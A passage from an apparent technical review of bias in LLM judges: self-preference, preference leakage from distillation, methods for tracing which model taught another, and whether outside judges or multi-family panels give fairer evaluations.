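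Evidence from newer models supports this. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without names. The measure again compares judgements of the same answer, subtracting the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places, and they can't all have been right.

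GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest effect. It ranked its own answers 1.7th on average, while the other judges ranked them 4.7th, close to the middle of the table. Neither careless nor skilled judging should raise middling answers that far.

Simpler measures would have been misleading here too. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the other judges also put them about second on average, so favouritism could raise them by only about one place. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above just 18.8% of the competition, but that was a third of a place higher than the other judges ranked them. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher, evidently because it marked its rivals even more harshly.

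Doctors have not finished checking the answers in the study by Ansari and colleagues, so the researchers can tell that the judges disagree in a self-serving direction but not how good each answer was. They also measured family preference, which averaged 1.27 places, but they can't separate it from self-preference because that figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers.

### Using human scores as the standard

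With enough human grades, a regression can estimate self-preference and family preference separately. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts. Three trained people scored every answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and the nine models scored the answers as well. The researchers then fitted an equation that, leaving out an adjustment for the quality being scored, looks like this:

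judge's score = a + d + β × H + γ × own + λ × family + error

H is the average human score. The term a is a constant shared by all judges, d is how generously the judge scores overall, and β is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The variable "own" is 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ measures self-preference. "Family" is 1 when another model from the judge's family wrote it, so λ measures family preference.

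Suppose that β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer and 0.65 to its own. If the judge's own answers were worse, this bonus could offset the difference in quality and make the judge look fair. Because every judge has its own β, the equation also accounts for some judges being more discerning than others, which the fixed-candidate measure does not.

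The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a bonus. Two older Claude models gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured their relatives, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. These bonuses were often small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only 0.02 apart.

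The results depend on the human scores, because the equation counts any real difference in quality that people miss as bias. The estimates also rest on the assumption that people and judges share other tastes, such as a liking for long answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this by adding length to the equation, and separately by replacing the human scores with those of models from other families. Neither change altered the estimates much.

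*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler measure, which subtracts a trusted score for the judge's own answers from the score the judge gives them. This is easy to calculate but doesn't account for the judge's skill. If the judge's own answers deserve to win 30% of the time, but it picks at random, it will choose them 50% of the time and seem to favour them by 20 percentage points.

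### Using answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming offer a firmer standard because a program can check which answers are right. Chen, Wei and colleagues used such tasks to test how much of a model's preference for its own answers is justified by their quality. Each of their 11 judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models. The models that were best at the tasks chose their own answers most often, and they were usually right to do so. In mathematics comparisons where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer.

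More worryingly, when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. The two findings are compatible because the model was seldom wrong when its rival was right. Stronger models generally had fewer of these cases but chose their own wrong answer in a larger share of them. Judges did so less often when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

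Replacing overall verdicts with precise yes-or-no criteria might remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can verify. These included instructions such as "no commas", from the IFEval test, and 5,685 checks on computer programs, from the LiveCodeBench test. For each of 12 judges, they measured how often the judge passed answers on criteria that the answers had failed. They divided this false-pass rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

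On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only a few clearly so. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also 12 times as likely to wrongly pass a program from its relative, GPT-oss-120B, as one from an unrelated model. GPT-5's ratios exaggerate the problem, because it judged 97% of the criteria correctly. When a judge rarely passes a failed program, a few extra mistakes multiply the rate many times over.

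Another possible explanation is that a strong model's errors are subtle and would fool any judge. To test this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs into four groups by how hard they were for all 12 judges and compared programs within each group. GPT-5's ratio fell but was still between 7 and 15 in three groups. In the easiest group, GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own programs.

### How much of the evidence is confusion?

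A model that gets a question wrong may also not know enough to judge answers to it, so a vote for its own wrong answer may reflect confusion rather than bias. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question and repeating the comparison. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

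In general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42.7% of the time. The 19.3-point difference is self-preference, and the remaining 42.7 points are confusion.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect.

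That average understates the effect in strong models. It weights every combination of model and task equally, including many weak models that voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models' wrong answers. In those cases the effect fell by more than 100%, which raises the average reduction. For Qwen2.5-72B the effect fell by 60% to 69%, so 31% to 40% of its self-preference remained across the three tasks. The researchers accept that self-preference exists and say that earlier work often looked for it in the wrong models.

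Pombal and colleagues ran a similar control on a newer model. On medical conversations, they compared GPT-5's false passes for itself and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only criteria both models had failed. GPT-5 was 46% more likely to wrongly pass itself than Claude, compared with 52% without the restriction. Here, though, because no program can check bedside manner, five other judges decided by majority vote what counted as a failure.

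On a leaderboard, a judge's confusion can be as harmful as favouritism. A judge is most easily confused by the questions its own model gets wrong, so it overlooks those errors but catches a rival's errors on questions it understands. Its own model then scores higher even if the judge doesn't favour its own answers. An unrelated judge with different gaps in its knowledge would help with both problems, whereas a more capable judge mainly helps with confusion.

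### Does predictable text explain the preference?

A judge might favour its own answers because it recognises them, or because it rates a certain kind of text highly and also writes that kind. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) argued for the second explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text word by word. Judges gave higher ratings to text with low perplexity, whether or not they had written it. A model's own answers naturally have low perplexity, so this tendency would be enough to produce self-preference.

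Awuni and colleagues found that this idea extends to families. On average, a judge assigned each token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 50% in its own family's answers and 25% in other families' answers. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the effect of sharing a family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of the bias, because good answers may be easier to predict, or something else may make relatives' answers both predictable and appealing. Testing for causation would require varying predictability while keeping quality the same.

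The main evidence against the theory that predictability explains favouritism comes from Pombal and colleagues, who compared answers of similar predictability. Even among the quarter of programs that each judge found most predictable, judges wrongly passed their own about 1.5 times as often as those of unrelated models. Recognition seemed to matter more, as the ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

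Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' wording from the test. They had ten models choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then had the same models score the selections from 1 to 7. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could tell which of the ten models had made one 50.7% of the time. But once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, self-preference was almost exactly zero. That figure excludes two judges that barely distinguished between the selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of those judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. With them included, self-preference was 0.18 points.

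In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges whether a selection was "your own" or came from another language model, sometimes falsely. The "your own" label raised scores by about 0.4 points whether or not it was true. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, showing model names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A judge told that an answer is by "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not connect the name with itself.

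Preference leakage may arise because judges favour text they can easily predict. Fine-tuning trains a student to write like its generator, and the generator's relatives can probably predict that text easily too. Recognition is a poor explanation, because the judges that Li and colleagues tested could not reliably identify their own students' answers.

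## Choosing a judge from a different family

If judges overrate models trained by their relatives, the simplest remedy is to use a judge from another family. This works only if the bias shrinks as the judge becomes less closely related to the model that generated the training data, and if a judge from outside the family is neutral between the candidates. Whoever picks the judge also has to know which models are related and find an unrelated one that is competent and affordable. The evidence that bias shrinks with distance is fairly good, but the other assumptions are less certain.

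### Does the bias shrink with distance?

Li and colleagues measured preference leakage at several degrees of relatedness, using Mistral students and judges from the GPT and Gemini families:

| Link between generator and judge | Judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
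| Inheritance, new prompts | GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4-turbo, Gemini-1.5-pro | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini-1.0-pro | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiments, the judge's influence had to pass through an extra model. Li and colleagues had the existing Mistral students write new training answers, then trained fresh Mistral models on them. The new students had not been trained on any text written by GPT-4o or Gemini, yet their average scores were almost as high as those of direct students, and higher on AlpacaEval. The three averages are too close to rank, given that rewording the judge's instructions once moved a score by ten points. An intermediate model evidently offers little protection, at least when it and the new student start from the same pretrained model, as they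 did here.

Switching to a sibling of the generator helped much more, cutting the average to 8.9%. Weak judging is unlikely to explain this drop, because GPT-4 Turbo was the default judge on both tests and Gemini-1.5-pro is the larger sibling of Gemini-1.5-flash.

Weak judging could explain the further drop to 2.8%, because GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro were older and less capable. A judge that can't tell two answers apart splits its votes evenly, so guessing pulls the score towards zero just as fairness does. If the older judges guessed on a share r of the questions and otherwise judged like the newer ones, the gap between their win rates would shrink from D to (1 − r) × D, and the score by about the same factor. r would have to be about 0.7 to explain the drop from 7.6% to 2.2% on AlpacaEval.

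Weak judges can guess this much, as Gemma's inconsistent judge did in the experiments by Awuni and colleagues. The 2.8% could therefore come from distance, poor judging or both, so it's a bad reason to pick an outdated judge.

The table also omits the case that matters most here, a judge from another company. The preference leakage score can't cover that case because its formula requires each judge to have its own student, or a relative's student, in the comparison.

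### Is an outside judge neutral?

The main experiment did include outside judges, because the third generator also judged each pair of students. When the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini competed on AlpacaEval, each of those two judges preferred its own student. Li and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that LLaMA-3.3, which had no student in that contest, split its votes 49.5% to 50.5%, as one would hope from a neutral judge.

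An even split is only right if the students are equally good, though, and the other two contests look worse for the outsiders. The human verdicts on 100 AlpacaEval questions provide a check. In this table, each win rate is for the student named first, and the last two columns give the difference from the human figure in points:

| Students | Human win rate | Outside judge | Outside judge's win rate | Outsider's difference | Related judges' differences |
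|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0% | LLaMA-3.3 | 49.4% | −3.6 | GPT-4o +5.4, Gemini −12.8 |
| GPT-4o's against LLaMA's | 62.0% | Gemini-1.5 | 76.2% | +14.2 | GPT-4o +5.8, LLaMA +10.1 |
| LLaMA's against Gemini's | 36.0% | GPT-4o | 46.0% | +10.0 | LLaMA +3.0, Gemini −18.9 |

The outside judge, which had no student to favour, came closest to the human annotators in only one of the three contests, and in the second it was the furthest away. Outside and related judges both differed from the human figure by 9.3 points on average, but the related judges' errors favoured their own students in five cases out of six.

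With only 100 questions, gaps of this size may be noise, but the results on the full set of 805 questions are similar. Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 65.8% of the wins over LLaMA's student, while GPT-4o gave it 61.6%. GPT-4o gave LLaMA's student 43.1% of the wins over Gemini's student, while LLaMA gave it 39.5%. Both patterns recurred with the Qwen students. In these contests, each student won most often under a judge from another family.

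Using a judge from a different family as the baseline can also change which judge looks biased. On the 100 questions, GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured their own student by about nine points when compared with LLaMA's verdicts, but Gemini showed most of the favouritism when compared with human verdicts.

Li and colleagues also use a comparison between LLaMA-2 and an early Claude to support their idea that GPT-4 favours LLaMA models and their students. GPT-4 preferred LLaMA-2's answers 79.8% of the time, and human graders preferred them 76.2% of the time. The gap is small, and it leaves out ties, which GPT-4 and the human graders called at different rates.

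GPT-4o's verdicts on the students fit this idea, but they fit another equally well. GPT-4o may have favoured LLaMA's student, or it may have been biased against Gemini's, and in either case it wasn't neutral. A pairwise comparison can't separate the two explanations, because every win for one student is a loss for the other.

Models from different families may share tastes because they have come to behave alike. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, measured how differently nine models respond to the same prompts by turning each model's responses into a list of numbers and calculating the distances between the lists. Qwen and GPT models were only 0.045 to 0.065 apart, about the same as members of one family. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 differed most, at 0.103 to 0.145 from the others. The estimates rest on just five prompts, so the exact values mean little, but they suggest that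 a judge from a different company won't necessarily have different tastes.

### Hidden teachers

Such similarity may arise partly because models from different companies were trained on output from the same model. Some developers disclose this. OLMo 2, an open model, was trained partly on GPT-4o's answers, and the training data for another, Dream-7B, included text from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An outside judge for Dream-7B therefore has to come from neither the GPT nor the Claude family, although Dream-7B's name doesn't indicate a link to either.

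Many developers don't disclose anything, and some have reasons not to. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies allege that the companies have drawn billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. DeepSeek allegedly used such text to train its V3 and R1 models. Z.AI allegedly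 took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the six companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusations as a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance and called on the US to stop making unfounded accusations.

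Chinese officials have also defended distillation itself. In July talks, they told American officials that it was a standard way to develop AI and that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. The article also reports that distillation is legal and common elsewhere, and describes a review of more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described in a paper how they selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

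Whether the copying was theft or routine practice doesn't affect the choice of judge. If the agencies are right, these six companies' models were partly trained on the output of several American model families, so a GPT or Claude judge may overrate them. A judge built by one of the six could also overrate a model trained on GPT's output, because the judge may have learned from GPT too. In Li and colleagues' inheritance experiments, the generator was trained on the judge's text and the student learned from the generator. The experiments didn't include a judge that had learned from the generator, so the size of the bias in that case is unknown.

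### Tracing a teacher from its student's text

When developers won't name the generator, an outsider can try to identify it from the student's behaviour. The simplest method is to look for similar wording. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who Taught You That?* by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text from five different teachers. A classifier that relied on overall similarity between a student's text and a teacher's did barely better than chance.

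Grammatical patterns were better for identifying a student's teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so "the old dog slept" became "article, adjective, noun, verb". They then trained a classifier to recognise each teacher from its use of the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' writing. Given a student's text, the classifier picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

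They also tested whether a student's text is especially predictable to its own teacher, and often it wasn't. For instance, summaries written by Gemma's student were much harder for Gemma to predict than one would expect. This counts against the theory that preference leakage comes from judges favouring predictable text. However, GPT-2 is a weak student, and stronger students may imitate their teachers more closely.

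Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, looked for traces of distillation in well-known models. They had a judge rate from 1 to 5 how closely each model's answers resembled those of one version of GPT-4o. Another version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. They also counted how often models under pressure misreported their identity or developer. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 did so most often, and Claude and Doubao, a model from China's ByteDance, almost never did.

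These clues are not proof, because Lee and colleagues had no list of the models' real teachers to check them against, and a model can also pick up another chatbot's name from web pages. Pretrained models made such slips far more often than the finished assistants built from them. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the rate fell from 21% to zero. Lee and colleagues infer that pretrained models show more distillation. A simpler explanation is that later training taught the assistants their own names, which would hide the clue without removing the teacher's influence.

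Newer methods do much better under the right conditions. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. Each candidate teacher answers the same questions, and its score is

score = L(earlier version) − L(student)

Here L is the average loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the teacher's answers. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the student's loss alone is weak evidence of which teacher it learned from. The difference measures how much better the student predicts each teacher's answers than the earlier version did, and the teacher with the highest score is the likely source.

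Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher, from four candidates, for all 19 student models they had trained. In a separate test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. They also correctly picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for seven public models known to have learned from it.

The results were weaker when the true teacher might be missing from the list. The method then needs a threshold for how good the best match must be. It was right in 63 of 76 cases when the researchers had set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but in only 46 of 76 when the teacher was new. The method also needs the student's word probabilities and a suitable earlier version, which outsiders often can't get. Many commercial models hide their reasoning, and the method failed completely for students of R1 when the researchers removed R1's written reasoning and kept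 only its final answers.

Jang and colleagues avoid most of these requirements with SCOUT, a method that needs only text. Like Wadhwa and colleagues, they count grammatical patterns, but they build one profile for each candidate teacher and discard the patterns that all candidates use equally. They then check whether the student resembles a candidate more than the other candidates do, because some models write so plainly that every model resembles them.

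The researchers tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other developers had made by further training two students of R1. It identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, both with mathematical questions and with ordinary conversation. They also tested it on smaller students trained for the purpose, 19 per subject, and it found the teacher of 18 in mathematics and 15 in conversation. When they removed the true teacher from the list, SCOUT never named another model. When they instead asked two language models to name the teacher of the 12 public models, the answers were almost always right in mathematics but almost always wrong in conversation.

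SCOUT is poor at telling close relatives apart, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the list included siblings of the teacher. This is a serious flaw in a legal dispute over who copied whom, but it matters less for choosing a judge because the teacher's siblings are all unsuitable anyway. A harder problem is that enough later training can erase the traces, so failing to find a teacher doesn't show that there wasn't one. Jang and colleagues also don't say how an outsider should decide which candidates to list.

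A generator's owner can make it easier to trace models trained on its output by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to everything it writes. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on 40,000 watermarked passages. They detected the pattern in about 80% of the texts that model wrote, compared with 1.4% or less for models trained on an unwatermarked generator's text. But the method only works for people who can test for the watermark, and the owner must have added it before anyone collected the text.

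A model's ancestry can also go back further than any of these methods can trace. When Rawat and colleagues examined R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 ranked among the likeliest teachers. They call this finding preliminary, and one of the six researchers works at OpenAI. If it is right, R1 learned partly from o1, so a GPT judge is distantly related to R1, its students and the 12 public models descended from those students. SCOUT would report only R1. Nobody has measured how much preference leakage remains after that many generations.

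### Finding a good enough outsider

Cost is seldom the main obstacle to adding a second judge. The candidate's answers already exist, so they only need to be judged again, which is cheap on tests like AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

Competence is harder to establish, because a general ranking of models may not show which models judge well. Wang and colleagues studied a related task. Qwen2.5-72B answered questions that contained a misleading hint, such as a remark that most people had chosen option B. A second model then checked Qwen's reasoning and gave its own final answer.

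Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time when it answered the questions with the majority hint alone, but only 40.0% of the time when it was shown Qwen's reasoning. GPT-4o was the best checker for three of the four kinds of hint. For the fourth, in which the user stated a preference, it scored 64.0%, slightly worse than the 65.5% Qwen scored without a checker. The Chinese model GLM-5 scored 89.0% with that hint.

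These results also count against simply picking the most distant model. Kimi behaved least like the others and did badly with two kinds of hint, whereas GPT-4o did well despite behaving much like Qwen. The hints were artificial, and the experiment didn't measure favouritism towards students, but it suggests testing a prospective judge on the task it will do, using a sample of answers that people have already graded. When Wang and colleagues used a separate set of examples to help choose a checker for each kind of hint, accuracy reached 88.4%, compared with 82.4% for the best single checker and 80.5% with no checker.

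Even competent judges from unrelated families can differ in strictness, as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemma-4-31B-it did in the dental trial. If a team switches from a related judge to an unrelated one and the score falls, the team can't tell how much of the fall comes from removing bias and how much from the new judge being stricter. Having both judges also grade an unrelated model helps, because a stricter judge should lower that model's score too.

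Benchmark designers have often chosen the strongest judge rather than an independent one. AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-bench, for example, use GPT-4 judges. Researchers have done the same in their own work. In their preference leakage study, Li and colleagues list six papers that used the same or related models to write training data and to evaluate the results. One is an earlier paper by Sun, one of the study's lead authors.

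Arena-Hard 2.0 uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, so a student of only one of these families has one related and one unrelated judge, while a student of both is related to both judges.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares each candidate's answers with its own, which serve as the baseline. Self-preference would lower every candidate's win rate, while preference leakage would raise the win rate of a candidate taught by GPT-4. That candidate can therefore have an unfair advantage over unrelated candidates in the ranking. An outside judge removes both effects, so the GPT-4 student's win rate could rise or fall, even if the test becomes fairer.

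A separate judge is easiest to arrange when a team is testing a single student and knows its own training data. It is harder for a public leaderboard, which ranks many candidates with different teachers. Suppose Wren has a rival, Finch, trained on text from another family, Kestrel. A Kestrel judge would be related to Finch but not to Wren, and a Heron judge would be related to Wren but not to Finch. The leaderboard could give each candidate an unrelated judge, but then their win rates would not be comparable. It could instead use a judge from a third family for both, but only until someone enters a student of that family. With enough candidates, every strong judge is likely to be related to at least one of them.

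## Panels of judges from several families

Testers who can't find a judge unrelated to every candidate often use a panel. Several judges score the same answers, and the testers average the scores or take a majority vote.

People hope a panel will help in two ways. First, opposite biases may cancel. Suppose Wren, which learned from Heron's text, competes with Finch, which learned from Kestrel's. If a Heron judge gives Wren six points too many and a Kestrel judge gives it six too few, their average is right. Second, independent errors may average out. Every judge misreads some answers, but if the judges misread different ones, the majority will outvote each mistake.

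Adding judges doesn't guarantee either benefit. If Finch had no tie to any judge, a panel of one Heron judge and two unrelated ones would still leave a bias of two points, down from six. If every judge shared Heron's bias, a panel of any size would still give Wren six points too many.

Li, Sun and colleagues didn't test panels in their preference leakage study, but their comparison with human verdicts shows how a panel would have done. The table gives the error, in points, of each judge and of the three judges' average, measured against the human win rate for the student named first.

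| Students | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5 | LLaMA-3.3 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | +5.4 | −12.8 | −3.6 | −3.7 |
| GPT-4o's against LLaMA's | +5.8 | +14.2 | +10.1 | +10.0 |
| LLaMA's against Gemini's | +10.0 | −18.9 | +3.0 | −2.0 |

A single judge differed from the human figure by 9.3 points on average, and the panel would have differed by 5.2. The improvement comes from the two contests in which the judges erred in opposite directions. In the other contest, all three favoured GPT-4o's student, so averaging them hardly helped. These error estimates are rough because there were human verdicts on only 100 questions.

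### The original proposal

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones. The researchers, who worked at Cohere, formed a panel of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and compared it with GPT-4, the usual judge at the time.

On factual questions, the judges saw the correct answer and voted on whether the candidate's answer matched it. The researchers measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

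| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions, but so did Haiku alone, which also beat the panel on HotpotQA. GPT-4 was an unusually weak baseline here. When the researchers told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

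The panel did better on the open-ended questions of Arena-Hard, where the researchers averaged the judges' scores. Its ranking of the candidates was closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking than any single judge's was. It also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

Verga and colleagues tested for bias by comparing the accuracy each judge assigned to each candidate model with the accuracy people assigned to it. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge. On one set of questions, each model that also served as a judge gave itself a higher score than any other judge gave it. The panel reduced this self-preference but didn't remove it, because its members still voted on their own answers.

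### Removing the related judge

A tester could instead remove the related judge's vote. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) includes this option in an open-source tool that ranks models for a task with no trustworthy test. CoEval calls its models teachers, students and judges, but "teacher" and "student" don't have the meanings used so far. A CoEval teacher writes test questions rather than training data, and its students are the candidates.

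A CoEval user starts with a short description of the task, such as assessing how two drugs interact in a particular patient. The teacher lists the ways questions should vary, such as the severity of the interaction and whether the patient is pregnant, and writes a marking guide. It then writes new questions to cover the combinations. The candidates answer them, and judges from several vendors mark every answer using the guide. CoEval converts the marks to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. It can leave out judges from a candidate's own vendor when calculating that candidate's score.

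When Apartsin and Aperstein applied this rule to their rankings, no candidate changed place and no score moved by more than 0.016. They conclude that a panel from several vendors was already robust to favouritism, but the evidence is weak. In one ranking, the three judges had agreed on every answer, so leaving one out could not have changed anything. In the largest comparison, with six candidates and 100 questions, all three judges marked every answer, although four candidates came from the judges' own vendors.

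More importantly, the rule doesn't address preference leakage. Wren and the Heron judge come from different companies, so the Heron judge would still vote on Wren's answers. The tester would instead have to leave out judges related to Wren's generator, but developers often don't disclose which generator they used.

CoEval offers better evidence that opposite biases can cancel. On its panel of four judges, the two OpenAI models tended to give longer answers lower scores, while the two small open models tended to give them higher scores. The correlation between length and score was −0.177 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and +0.234 for SmolLM2, a very small open model. For the panel's average score it was 0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero. If all four judges had favoured long answers, as GPT-4 Turbo did on AlpacaEval, their average would have favoured them too.

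Adding weak judges to balance a panel can make it less consistent. When Apartsin and Aperstein added judges that agreed less with the others, a measure of the panel's consistency fell from 0.70 with two judges to 0.45 with three and 0.40 with four. CoEval can reduce the influence of such judges by giving more weight to those that agree with the rest. This worked well against judges that gave random scores, even when six of them joined four competent ones. But when five judges with the same systematic error joined four competent ones, the five formed the consensus and reversed the ranking. A preference for Heron-like answers could gain weight in the same way if most of the panel shared it.

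### When a harsh judge reverses the ranking

Leaving out related judges also means that different judges score different candidates. Suppose a panel has one judge from each of three families, Heron, Kestrel and Plover. None of them favours any candidate, but the Kestrel judge scores every answer 0.15 lower than the other two would. The tester leaves out the Heron judge for Wren and the Kestrel judge for Finch.

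| Judge | Wren | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.70 (left out) | 0.65 |
| Kestrel | 0.55 | 0.50 (left out) |
| Plover | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Average of all three | 0.650 | 0.600 |
| Average under the rule | 0.625 | 0.650 |

All three judges rate Wren higher than Finch, yet the rule puts Finch ahead because it leaves the harsh judge out of Finch's score. A difference of 0.15 is realistic, because two unrelated judges in the dental trial differed by almost 0.2 on the same student.

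The tester can correct for this by treating each score as the sum of the candidate's quality, q, and the judge's leniency, s, which is negative for a harsh judge:

score(j, c) = q(c) + s(j) + error

Estimating s requires candidates that several judges have marked. Suppose a third candidate, Robin, is unrelated to all the judges and gets 0.60 from Heron and Plover but 0.45 from Kestrel. Adding 0.15 to all of Kestrel's marks raises Wren's score to 0.70, ahead of Finch's 0.65. Without Robin, only Plover would have marked more than one candidate under the rule, so the other judges' marks would add nothing to the comparison.

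The correction assumes that a judge is equally harsh to every candidate. If Kestrel were harsh only towards weak answers, a constant correction of 0.15 would be too large for some candidates and too small for others. CoEval's standard score does not correct for harshness, although Apartsin and Aperstein control for it when they measure self-preference.

Pairwise comparison avoids most of the problem, because the same judges see both answers. But the tester must leave out every judge related to either candidate. When Wren is compared with Finch, that leaves only one judge, Plover, instead of a panel.

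### How many votes is a panel worth?

A panel's errors average out less when its judges often make the same mistakes. The effective number of votes measures this as the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel.

For each question, let a judge's error be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose there are k judges, each judge's errors have the same variance, v, and the errors of any two judges have the same correlation, r. The average of the k errors then has a variance made up of k variances and k × (k − 1) covariances:

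( k × v + k × (k − 1) × r × v ) / k² = v × ( 1 + (k − 1) × r ) / k

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / ( 1 + (k − 1) × r )

Nine judges count as nine independent votes when the correlation r is 0, and as one vote when it is 1. With a correlation of 0.391, they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

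The 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel's nine models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, the judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

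The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time on its own. Kohli also simulated a panel of judges that made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, just as often and on questions of similar difficulty, but independently of each other. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time.

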